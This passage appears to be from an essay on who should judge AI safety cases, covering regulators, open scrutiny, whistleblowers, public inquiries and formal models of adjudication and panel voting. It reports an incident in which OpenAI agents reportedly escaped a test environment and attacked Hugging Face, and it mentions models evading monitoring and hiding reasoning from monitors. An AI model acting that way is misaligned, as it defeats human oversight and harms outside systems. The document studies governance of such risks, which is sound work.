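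Political control is a more serious problem. In April 2026, days after CAISI's new director started, the White House asked him to resign. He was a former Anthropic researcher, and some officials thought the request stemmed from the administration's feud with the company. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, but a federal judge paused the designation. Trump has since put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of AI policy across the government, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). A president who could also approve or block models might use that power to reward friends and punish critics.

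Defenders reply that the law can protect a regulator with fixed terms for its leaders, published criteria, written reasons and appeals to a court. The judge's ruling on the Pentagon's designation shows that courts can restrain a government even without a specialised regime. Such protection has limits, since Trump dismissed a commissioner of the NRC in June 2025 even though Congress designed the agency to be independent. But politics would also play a part without a regulator, because the White House has already shown that it can interrupt the release of a model. A statute could at least force the White House to give its reasons in public.

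Secrecy removes much of that protection. The government has reason to classify its hacking benchmark, since publishing it could help adversaries learn which attacks officials can detect. But Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, check the standard. Officials with security clearance could do this without publishing the benchmark.

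The public would still be unable to check the authority's decision. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). If the authority judged Model M under an unpublished framework like this, the civil group would not know whether the limit was 30 tasks or 80, so it could not write a contention specific enough for an American nuclear board to admit.

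## The view that open scientific and public scrutiny should decide

If the civil group never saw the evidence, it could not contest a decision by a certifier or the developer's board either. Some people therefore think that no single body should make the final decision. Developers and evaluators would publish their evidence, anyone could challenge the argument, and a safety claim would stand only while it survived those challenges, as a claim in physics does.

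Open scrutiny is attractive mainly because a large and varied group of critics finds mistakes that a small one misses. Six people working only from published documents found serious gaps in Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, and they might have missed others that a hospital engineer or an economist would notice.

### Cotra's argument for publishing evidence

Cotra argues in her September 2026 essay that companies' claims about risk are still too imprecise for anyone to verify, so the field needs much more evidence before it needs auditors. She thinks companies should publish more of it themselves, and outside investigators should form hypotheses about the risks, find ways to test them, and publish the results along with their conclusions.

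Suppose a developer claims that its model "rarely" tries to evade monitoring. An auditor can confirm that the developer ran the tests it lists, but can't say whether the claim is true, because "rarely" has no agreed meaning. An investigator would search the logs for attempts at evasion, change the model's instructions to see what makes such attempts more common, and publish the cases. Readers could then decide how worried to be.

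Cotra expects three benefits from this:

- Companies would learn from one another. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to exchange details in private, so they read one another's published reports, which seldom explain a safety method well enough to copy it.
- Scientists outside the companies could take part in debates about standards. A catastrophe would harm them too, but they gain much less than employees do from faster progress, so they would probably weigh safety and speed differently.
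- Readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, a careful investigation looks the same as a lenient one. Publishing the evidence and methods would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

Her example is METR's report on an attack in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. Readers still have to trust METR to report the evidence honestly, but they can judge for themselves what it means.

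The third benefit is the most persuasive because it would also help with the problem of companies choosing their own evaluators. But it depends on the developer's consent, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's November assessment showed.

Cotra thinks the industry will probably need shared technical standards, enforced on every company and across borders, and that nobody can write them until outsiders know what companies currently do and how well it works. She does not want open debate to replace a decision, so people who want open scrutiny to settle whether a safety case is acceptable go further than she does.

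### Who may challenge, and on what ground

If anyone may attack a safety case, the developer of Model M has to know which attacks it must answer. A challenger might claim a right to an answer on four different grounds:

| Ground | Challenger | Objection to Model M | What the challenger needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A university security researcher | The 100 tasks include no attacks on hospital equipment | The test method, and permission to probe the model |
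| Exposure to the risk | The civil group's patients | A threshold of 50 is too high | A plain account of the harm the developer expects |
| Inside knowledge | An engineer at the developer | The team dropped ten tasks that the model had solved | Protection from dismissal |
| Public office | A state attorney general | The developer told the public that its tests were stricter than they were | Power to demand documents |

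None of these grounds makes an objection true. If the team did drop ten tasks, the score of 31 is misleading no matter who points it out. A rule that only experts may object would also stop the patients from objecting to the threshold, on which a security researcher has no special authority. The developer should therefore have to answer any specific, supported objection, but could give one answer to everyone who raises the same point.

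The challenger's ground matters more when they want more than an answer. Giving someone unpublished evidence takes the developer's time and creates a security risk, so it is reasonable to ask why that person should have it. The engineer already has the evidence and needs a safe way to use it.

Public office is the strongest ground in practice, because officials can go to court. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on behalf of the state's people. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it had published a technical report and commissioned an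 independent one. No court has tested the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Even an attorney general can struggle to get evidence. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI and complained of receiving little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

### Independent researchers

A researcher who wants to know whether Model M will help with an attack has to try to get it to help. Developers' terms of use often forbid this, and she may lose her account or receive a lawyer's letter. She may well decide to study something else and never raise her objection.

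In software security, many companies already promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and report them by agreed rules, and some pay for the reports. At a workshop of Stanford, MIT and Princeton researchers in October 2024, many speakers wanted similar "safe harbors" for people who test AI systems, according to Princeton's blog Freedom to Tinker. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said testers of ordinary software know whom to tell about a flaw and when, but he had no clear rule on whom to tell about a flaw in an AI model, which may affect every business that has built a product on it. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme for reporting AI flaws that included a way to adjudicate disputes about them.

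A safe harbour should cover a researcher who attacks a copy of a hospital system in her own laboratory, but not one who attacks a working hospital. It wouldn't help before a release, when the public has no model to test, so some researchers would need early access to influence the initial release decision.

When developers publish a model's weights, outsiders can study it without asking permission. An open letter that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in August 2026 argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas many people can examine an open model and improve its safeguards. This is a good argument for scrutiny, but it gives little support for letting scrutiny decide whether to accept a safety case, because nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

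### Employees and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees know about results that never reach a report. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies not to punish staff who disclose confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Whistleblower laws now protect some reports to officials. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned more ordinary contact between company staff and outside safety researchers.

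On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three had argued that OpenAI should keep its models' written reasoning readable, because staff use it to detect misbehaviour. They had used it to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In August Balesni and colleagues drafted a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak was on the team that worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and METR had also engaged Greenblatt for that investigation.

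On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal.

OpenAI told AFP that the three employees had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. After the three published a letter to the board, OpenAI's research leaders replied that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns, Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach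 of trust’* reports. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

Two of the three researchers linked their dismissals to their work with outsiders. Korbak said OpenAI had told him that he breached its trust by dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". Balesni attributed the dismissal to speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, had opened one sensitive message by mistake and had reported it at once. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

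All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes their letter, in which they say that they followed the working norms of the time and discussed their outside contacts with board members and executives.

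Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI did not say what the further breach was. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is sceptical of the company but accepts that it may have legal and ethical reasons for silence. OpenAI also has reason to worry about secrets, since authorities had arrested a man weeks earlier on suspicion of bugging its meeting rooms. Whoever is right, employees who do not know which contacts are allowed will be safest avoiding all of them, and Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

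A partial answer came on 16 November, when OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the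 arrangement.

Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the three dismissed researchers see these terms as a retreat from the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Under such terms, the engineer who knows about the ten missing tasks could not discuss them with an evaluator without her employer knowing. The rule is clearer than what came before, but it discourages the reports that outsiders most need.

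### The lay public and the Sizewell B inquiry

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object to companies setting their own thresholds when the risks fall on everyone. They want government, academia and civil society to help set them, and recommend wide deliberation and a margin of safety for what nobody can measure well. The groups they name are mostly organisations, though, and a patient may not feel that a university or a campaign group represents her.

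Britain tried a more open method when the Central Electricity Generating Board proposed to build its first pressurised water reactor, Sizewell B, in Suffolk. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, held a public inquiry from January 1983 to March 1985, with hearings on 340 days, most of them near the site. Expert assessors helped him with the technical evidence. Local people and national groups could give evidence and question the Board's witnesses, so the engineers had to defend their safety claims in public. The government refused to pay the objectors' costs, which left them with far fewer lawyers and experts than the Board.

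Layfield advised the ministers who made the decision. He recommended approval, and the government gave it in March 1987, so the objectors did not stop the plant. The inquiry had more effect on the rules for later plants, through the regulator's guidelines on tolerable risk.

Holding an inquiry of that length for every model would be absurd and unnecessary. A single public inquiry could consider how much hacking ability is acceptable in a freely available model and what safeguards such a model should have. Its answer would apply to Model M and its competitors until someone showed that circumstances had changed. The patients would need money for a lawyer and an expert, or the developer's witnesses would face little serious questioning.

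### Hazardous and commercial information

Openness can increase the danger that a safety case is meant to control. If Model M's developer published all 100 hacking tasks with the model's successful solutions, it would give criminals worked examples. Later models might also learn the published tasks during training, which would make their scores a less reliable measure of hacking ability.

The developer can still publish how it chose the tasks, what tools the model had, how many attempts it got, and what kinds of task it failed. Researchers vetted by the developer or an authority could examine the tasks themselves. This would let the security researcher discover that none of the tasks involves hospital equipment, without giving anyone an attack to copy.

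Commercial secrets are harder to deal with when the safety claim depends on them. Whether people can read a model's reasoning depends partly on its design, which OpenAI guards closely. Outsiders could test the claim without the full design if the company published measurements of how much of the reasoning its monitors can follow. OpenAI has released some of its tests for this. A company could choose flattering measurements, so an independent party would also have to run them. Cotra accepts that investigators will have to leave things out to protect intellectual property.

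### Debate without a decision

Scientists can leave a question open for decades, but the developer has to either release Model M or not. Suppose the developer and its critics are still arguing when the planned release date arrives. If the developer may go ahead while the argument continues, the developer has decided. If it must wait until nobody objects, a competitor or one stubborn critic can block the release by continuing to object.

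Defenders of open scrutiny can reply that scientists do act on unsettled questions, and that most bad objections lose support once others have answered them. Answering them takes time and willing experts, and few people will do work like the review of the DeepMind case for every new model without pay.

A fixed comment period would help. The developer could publish its case three weeks before release, accept objections from anyone, and answer each distinct objection in writing. This would give the patients and the security researcher an answer without giving either a veto. But the developer will usually think its own answers are good enough, so someone else has to judge them.

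## What a neutral decider adds in formal models of dispute

Without a judge, the developer can keep insisting that Model M is safe enough and the evaluator can keep denying it, because the rules of a two-party discussion don't force either side to concede. Courts solve this by letting a third person decide, so a plaintiff has to persuade the judge, not the defendant.

*A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Prakken, 2008) sets out exact rules for a dispute with a neutral decider. Most earlier models in AI and law, a field that builds computer models of legal reasoning, covered only the two opponents or limited the judge to managing turns and declaring claims true or false. Prakken wanted to include the rulings that settle many real cases, such as those on which evidence counts and who has to prove what.

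### The rules of the game

The game has a plaintiff, a defendant and an adjudicator. In the argumentation phase, the plaintiff and defendant argue their cases while the adjudicator mostly supervises. In the decision phase, only the adjudicator may act.

| Player | Moves in the argumentation phase | Moves in the decision phase |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff and defendant | Make a claim, ask why, give an argument, concede, retract, end the turn | None |
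| Adjudicator | Rule a move illegal, assign a burden of proof, end the turn, close the phase | Give arguments, end the game |

Almost every move either attacks an earlier move or gives way to it. Asking "why?" attacks a claim, and conceding gives way. At any moment each move is either in or out. A move is out if some attack on it is in. It is in if nobody has replied to it, if every attack on it is out, or if the opponent has given way. The plaintiff is ahead while the opening claim is in, and otherwise the defendant is. After each turn, the adjudicator checks what the party did and gives the next turn to whoever is behind.

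Suppose the developer brings Model M before a public authority and claims that the model would solve fewer than 50 tasks for a real attacker. The evaluator asks why. That puts the claim out, so the developer has to reply. The developer cites the score of 31, which puts the claim back in. The evaluator objects that tools were missing, which puts it out again, and the developer restores it by citing the second round of tests. Each reply changes who would win if the game stopped there, and the party that would lose has to answer.

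### Rulings during the argument

Prakken distinguishes three burdens of proof, which people often run together:

| Burden | What it requires of a party | Where it comes from | Example from Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | To offer evidence on a disputed point | The adjudicator assigns it. By default it falls on whoever made the statement | The developer must produce test results once the evaluator disputes its claim |
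| Persuasion | To convince the adjudicator, and to lose the point if the evidence balances | The adjudicator assigns it between the two phases, following the law | The developer loses if its tests and the evaluator's doubts weigh the same |
| Tactical | To reply now or stay behind | Nobody assigns it. It follows from the state of the argument | The evaluator must answer the score of 38 |

A party can try to shift the burden of production. When the evaluator asks why Model M would solve fewer than 50 tasks, the developer can ask in return why it would solve 50 or more. The adjudicator must then decide who has to produce evidence. If the adjudicator sided with the developer, the evaluator would have to show that the model is dangerous, with far less access to it than the developer has.

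The adjudicator can also rule a move illegal, for example because evidence came in too late, and nobody may reply to that move afterwards. Prakken argues that a procedural ruling should settle the matter, and he treats an appeal as a new game. In the basic version, the adjudicator gives no reasons for these rulings. Prakken suggests an extension in which the parties argue about a procedural question before the adjudicator rules on it. A public authority would need something like this extension to defend its rulings.

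His main example is an invented dispute over €500. The plaintiff says that the defendant signed a contract, received the goods and never paid. The defendant denies that the signature is hers, and each side points to other signatures as support. She adds that she was insane at the time, and produces a court document to prove it. The plaintiff calls the document a forgery and offers a laboratory report, which the judge refuses to admit because it arrived after the written stage.

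That refusal changes the outcome, because the plaintiff could defeat both of the defendant's attacks with the report but loses without it. This is tolerable in a contract case, since the plaintiff had a chance to meet the deadline. But if an authority refused a late report that Model M can attack hospital equipment, the patients would suffer the consequences even though they had not missed any deadline. A safety review should therefore enforce its deadlines more strictly against evidence of safety than against evidence of danger.

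### The decision as further argument

The adjudicator decides the case by adding arguments to those of the parties. Four questions need an answer:

- Are the premises that nobody disputed true?
- Would each argument support its conclusion if nobody had attacked it?
- Are there counterarguments that the parties missed?
- Which side is stronger in each remaining conflict?

The adjudicator rejects an inference by giving an undercutting argument. It settles a conflict between two arguments by giving a priority argument, which ranks one above the other. The arguments stand as the parties left them where the adjudicator stays silent.

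In the contract case the judge ranks the plaintiff's evidence about the signature above the defendant's, which is a priority argument. The plaintiff had also argued that he could not have known about the defendant's insanity, because she looked normal throughout the negotiations. The judge replies that the plaintiff could have checked the court's register. This undercuts that argument, and the plaintiff loses.

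The authority could decide about Model M in the same way. It might rank the second round of tests above the evaluator's doubts about real attackers because the evaluator chose the tools. Or it might accept the score of 38 but reply that it shows little about hospitals, because none of the 100 tasks involves hospital equipment. A developer that loses for the second reason learns what to test next, which it would not learn from a refusal without reasons.

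The judge was the first to mention the court's register, and the plaintiff could not respond because the parties may not make moves in the decision phase. Technical experts on a safety panel would probably raise new points often, and some would be wrong. The authority could catch mistakes by sending both sides a draft of its decision, much as METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review of the Opus 4.6 report.

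### When the arguments balance

An adjudicator may find no reason to rank either argument above the other. Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, show how the burden of persuasion can then produce a result. They label the arguments in two stages. In the first they ignore the burden and use the cautious method that goes back to Dung, so that each argument comes out as accepted, rejected or undecided. In the second they leave the accepted and rejected arguments alone and return to the undecided ones:

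- If the burden falls on an argument's own conclusion, they reject the argument when a rival that it does not outrank is still unrejected, or when one of its own steps is still in doubt.
- If the burden falls on the opposite conclusion, they accept the argument, unless they have accepted a stronger rival or rejected one of its steps.
- If no burden applies, they accept the argument only when they have accepted all its steps and rejected every rival that it does not outrank. They reject it when they have rejected one of its steps or accepted a stronger rival. Otherwise it stays undecided.

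They illustrate this with two legal cases. In one, a patient has come to harm and nobody can tell whether the doctor followed the medical guidelines. Italian law requires the doctor to show that she was not negligent, so she loses. In the other, a woman has shot a robber in her house, and the evidence conflicts on whether he was threatening her or running away. The prosecution has to show that she did not act in self-defence, so the court acquits her. The doubt is much the same in both cases, but the outcomes differ because the law places the burden of proof differently.

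The dispute over Model M works the same way. The developer argues that its second-round tools matched those of a real attacker, so the model is below the threshold, and so it is safe enough. The evaluator argues that the tools did not match, so the model is above the threshold. Suppose the authority finds the two sides equally strong:

| Argument | Stage 1, no burden | Burden on "below the threshold" | Burden on "above the threshold" |
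|---|---|---|---|
| The tools matched a real attacker's | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| The tools did not match | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Model M is below the threshold | Undecided | Rejected | Accepted |
| Model M is above the threshold | Undecided | Accepted | Rejected |
| Model M is safe enough | Undecided | Rejected | Accepted |

On the same evidence, the developer loses if it has to prove that Model M is below the threshold, but wins if the evaluator has to prove that the model is above it. An authority that leaves the burden of proof unclear has therefore not said how it will decide a close case.

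The table also shows that "accepted" can mean very little. The authority accepts that Model M is above the threshold only because the developer failed to show otherwise, and it does not know whose account of the tools is right. Calegari and Sartor describe an alternative in which anyone who accepts a conclusion must also accept the steps behind it. The authority would then have to hold that the tools did not match a real attacker's. A public body should avoid this, because its unproven finding about criminals' tools might be used as evidence in the next case. It should say only that the developer did not show that the model is below the threshold.

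In the self-defence case, the defendant has to produce some evidence that she acted in self-defence, and the prosecution then has to persuade the court that she did not. An authority could treat someone who challenges a safety case like that defendant, much as American nuclear boards already treat petitioners.

The method assumes that the two sides are equally strong, which is itself an important judgement. If the authority ranks the developer's evidence about the tools above the evaluator's, the first stage accepts the safety claim and the burden is never applied. An official who wants to approve a model could do so by finding a slight advantage for the developer. Calegari and Sartor also leave standards of proof for later work. Civil courts usually ask which side is more likely to be right, whereas criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. For a model that might help someone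 attack a hospital, a stricter standard like the criminal one would make it harder for the authority to approve on a slight advantage.

### Three reviewers, two premises

A single adjudicator can be biased or wrong, so an authority might prefer a panel, like the three judges who hear American nuclear disputes. But combining the members' opinions is harder than it looks.

Say that three reviewers agree to release Model M only if the tests are sound and the threshold of 50 is low enough. They vote as follows:

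| | Are the tests sound? | Is the threshold low enough? | Release Model M? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel contradicts itself even though each reviewer is consistent. It votes two to one that the tests are sound and two to one that the threshold is low enough, then refuses the release that follows from those findings. Scholars call this the discursive dilemma. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it for courts, where several judges have to apply the same legal test.

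*On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation* (Caminada and Pigozzi, 2011) translates the dilemma into arguments that attack one another. Each of the six possible answers is an argument. The two answers to each premise attack each other, a "no" on either premise attacks "release", and "release" attacks "don't release". The majority rejects "release" but accepts neither argument that attacks it, so it has no ground for the rejection.

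Another proposal, by Iyad Rahwan and Fernando Tohmé, has the group vote on each argument separately and label it accepted, rejected or undecided, whichever gets the most votes. *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2016) calls this the argument-wise plurality rule. On the panel above, this rule reproduces the majority's inconsistent answer because it too treats each argument on its own.

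No voting rule escapes the difficulty for free. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that, when some of the questions are logically connected, no rule can meet four conditions at once:

1. It works for any combination of consistent opinions.
2. It always gives a complete and consistent group opinion.
3. It gives every member equal weight.
4. It treats every question alike, and looks only at the votes on that question.

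A panel therefore has to give up one of these conditions, and the choice can decide whether Model M goes on general release.

### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

The panel could vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow, but it would then release Model M although two of its three members would refuse. If it voted only on the conclusion, it would refuse the release without a shared reason to give the developer.

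How often each method goes wrong depends on the reviewers. Suppose each of the three reviewers answers each question correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. If one of the two premises is false, a vote on the premises wrongly releases the model about 17% of the time, and a vote on the conclusion does so about 11% of the time. If both premises are true, a vote on the premises correctly releases the model about 61% of the time, and a vote on the conclusion does so only about 49% of the time. A small panel that puts the burden of proof on the developer should vote on the conclusion, because that method makes fewer dangerous mistakes, though it also refuses more safe models.

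A very large panel should vote on the premises instead. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if voters are independent and each is better than chance, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as their number grows. Votes on the premises would almost always be right, while a vote on the conclusion would almost always reject a safe model, because each reviewer has only a 49% chance of accepting both premises. But safety panels will be small, and their members will have read the same documents and may make the same mistakes.

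Adding a premise makes the conflict worse. Suppose the release also depends on whether Model M's safeguards work, and each of the three reviewers rejects a different premise. Every premise passes by two votes to one, so a panel that votes on the premises releases a model that all three reviewers would refuse to release. Caminada and Pigozzi report that Klaus Nehring, who analysed a court case with this pattern, thought the group could still be right to overrule its members. If the premises are unrelated, the votes on them already contain everything the members know about the conclusion.

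Nehring's point is more convincing when the members know different things. Suppose Reviewer 1 is a security engineer who trusts the tests but dislikes the threshold, and Reviewer 2 is a hospital manager who accepts the threshold but distrusts the tests. Each objects only to the matter on which the other knows more. If each defers to the other on that matter, the panel has a decent case for releasing the model. If instead the engineer distrusts the tests and the manager dislikes the threshold, the panel should refuse, even though the vote totals would be the same. An authority could therefore assign each premise to the members best placed to judge it, giving up equal weight among members instead of consistency.

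### Decisions that every reviewer can defend

Caminada and Pigozzi instead want a group decision that each member can defend in public without arguing against their own beliefs, and they offer several procedures for reaching one. In the sceptical procedure, a chair goes through the arguments one at a time. The group accepts an argument if every member accepts it, rejects it if every member rejects it, and otherwise has no position. The chair then withdraws any position that the group can no longer justify, and repeats this until all the remaining positions are justified.

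The credulous procedure is more permissive. The group accepts an argument if at least one member accepts it and nobody rejects it, and the chair then checks the result in the same way. Suppose two reviewers agree that the tests are sound. One also thinks the threshold is low enough, and the other has no opinion on it. The sceptical procedure leaves the release undecided, while the credulous procedure approves it. Approval may be reasonable if the second reviewer lacks the expertise to judge the threshold, but not if she is waiting for evidence that the developer has not supplied.

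Both procedures leave all six arguments undecided for the three reviewers, because at least one reviewer accepts each argument and at least one rejects it. The procedures can even set aside a unanimous vote. Suppose the developer claims that 38 is an accurate score. One reviewer rejects this because the tools were too weak, so the true score is higher. Another rejects it because the tools were better than any criminal's, so the true score is lower. Both think the figure is wrong, but the group has no shared reason for rejecting it, so the procedures withdraw the rejection.

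If the developer bears the burden of proof, either procedure gives each reviewer something close to a veto. When one reviewer firmly rejects a premise, the premise stays undecided, and an undecided safety claim fails. That is appropriate for a claim that has to survive every challenger, but it also lets one stubborn reviewer block a good model. The panel would therefore still need an adjudicator to decide when the developer has answered a dissenter.

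### Assumptions that fail for AI safety cases

Prakken's adjudicator is neutral by definition. At the three companies whose frameworks appear earlier, however, the developer or its board takes the final decision, so one organisation is both plaintiff and adjudicator. The rules of the game would then allow it to exclude a critic's evidence, put the burden of proof on the critic, and rank its own tests above the critic's. The rules make a decision orderly, but somebody else has to appoint a fair adjudicator. A government office is not automatically neutral either, as Anthropic's negotiations with the White House over Fable 5 showed.

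The game also assumes a closed record, in which no party may add evidence after the argument ends and the adjudicator decides on the evidence already there. Evidence about an AI model keeps arriving, as it did for Opus 4.6 after its release. An authority still has to close the record at some point to reach a decision, but that decision can only cover the evidence up to that date.

In a contract case the judge applies law that existed before the dispute, but developers of frontier models write many of their own rules and sometimes rewrite them. The civil group's main complaint is about a rule, the threshold of 50. Prakken's protocol gives the group no way to attack the rules of the game, though he mentions a model by Gerard Vreeswijk in which players can debate the protocol itself. The group could still attack the threshold as a premise of the developer's argument, unless the authority has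 already fixed the number.

Even then, the group would need to be made a party to the dispute. Prakken's game has two opponents, and if one of them concedes the main claim, the adjudicator has to end the game in the other's favour. This makes sense for a dispute over a €500 debt, because nobody else is affected. But if the evaluator conceded that Model M is safe enough, the authority would have to approve it while the patients' objection was still unanswered. A version for safety cases would need at least one more rule, that a concession binds only the party that makes it.

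In the models of panels, all members start from the same arguments. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014) defines the problem as one framework of arguments that each member labels in their own reasonable way. If one reviewer has signed a confidentiality agreement and read the second round of tests, while the others know only the published case, they are labelling different frameworks. Their combined vote then mixes disagreement about Model M with ignorance of the evidence, so the panel should share the material before it votes.

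### Tests of the models

The examples in these papers are mostly invented cases about contracts, negligence and a bank rescue. Calegari and Sartor think burdens of proof also matter in risk management, but they apply their method only to legal disputes. A companion study, *Formalising Ordinary Legal Disputes* (Prakken, 2007), uses the adjudication model to reconstruct a real Dutch civil case.

A reconstruction can show that the rules can express what the parties and the judge did, but not that a judge who followed the rules would have decided better, since the judge had already decided without them. A civil case also has features that reviews of AI models lack, including settled law, a court that both sides must obey and a record that closes.

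The external review of Google DeepMind's scheming case would suit a similar study of a safety review, because both the case and the objections are public. Researchers could set out each objection as a move in the game, ask DeepMind to reply, and see where the rules break down. In a more demanding experiment, they would plant errors in an invented safety case and give it to two sets of panels, only one of which had to follow the rules. If the panels with rules found no more errors than the others, the rules would still make decisions easier to explain, but an authority would have little reason to expect safer decisions.

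## How acceptance varies with the values of the audience

The adjudicator in Prakken's game can rank arguments, but the rules give no basis for the ranking. In disputes about what to do, the ranking often depends on values. A patient and a software company may agree on every fact about Model M and still disagree about its release, because the patient cares most about protection from attacks and the company cares most about what users can do with the model.

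The philosopher Chaïm Perelman held that the strength of an argument depends on the audience that judges it. Bench-Capon (2003) built this idea into Dung's method in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*.

### When an attack succeeds

A value-based argumentation framework adds three things to Dung's arguments and attacks: a set of values, a function *val* that assigns one value to each argument, and a set of audiences. An audience is a group of judges who share one ranking of the values. For a given audience:

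x defeats y if and only if x attacks y and the audience does not rank val(y) above val(x).

An attack fails only when the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. It succeeds if the two arguments share a value, or if the audience has no preference between their values. To find what an audience accepts, one deletes the failed attacks and applies Dung's method to the arguments and the remaining attacks. Bench-Capon proved that this gives each audience exactly one answer, as long as no circle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. Any other circle breaks where an argument attacks one whose value the audience ranks higher.

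An argument is subjectively acceptable if at least one audience accepts it, and objectively acceptable if every audience does, however it ranks the values. An objectively acceptable argument can still be false.

### Model M under six rankings

Here are three arguments about Model M, in capitals to keep them apart from the earlier *a*, *b* and *c*:

- **A** promotes benefit: the developer should release Model M widely, because many people will find it useful.
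- **B** promotes protection and attacks A: the developer should not release it widely, because that exposes outsiders to misuse.
- **C** promotes equality and attacks B: restricting Model M would concentrate power in the hands of the few who have it.

Three values allow six rankings:

| Ranking, highest value first | Does B defeat A? | Does C defeat B? | The audience accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit, protection, equality | No | No | A, B, C |
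| Benefit, equality, protection | No | Yes | A, C |
| Protection, benefit, equality | Yes | No | B, C |
| Protection, equality, benefit | Yes | No | B, C |
| Equality, benefit, protection | No | Yes | A, C |
| Equality, protection, benefit | Yes, but C defends A | Yes | A, C |

All six audiences accept C, so C is objectively acceptable. Four accept A, which fails only when protection ranks first, and three accept B. The four audiences that accept A may not represent a majority of people, since most of the people at risk might share the two rankings that reject the release.

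The first audience accepts both A and B. It agrees that the release endangers outsiders but thinks the benefit is worth the danger. An authority that reasons this way should record the danger as a risk it has accepted, not as an objection the developer has refuted.

Oddly, the last audience accepts the release even though it ranks protection above benefit, because C has removed the only objection. Concern about concentrated power may be a good reason not to restrict Model M, but it doesn't protect the patients. Anyone using the framework has to remember that the danger B describes remains even after the framework drops B as a reason for restriction.

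C is acceptable to every audience only because nobody has attacked it. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, point out that when every argument has its own value, only arguments without attackers are objectively acceptable, because some audience will always rank the attacker's value first. If a critic replied that a few weeks of restricted access would concentrate very little power, C would no longer be objectively acceptable.

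### Answering an objection in its own terms

An attacked argument can still be acceptable to every audience if some of the arguments in the dispute share a value. Bench-Capon's example is a dispute about Hal, a diabetic who loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out. Hal's defence is that he needed it to save his life. The objection is that he infringed Carla's property rights. The reply is that he did not infringe them if he compensates her, which is also an argument about property.

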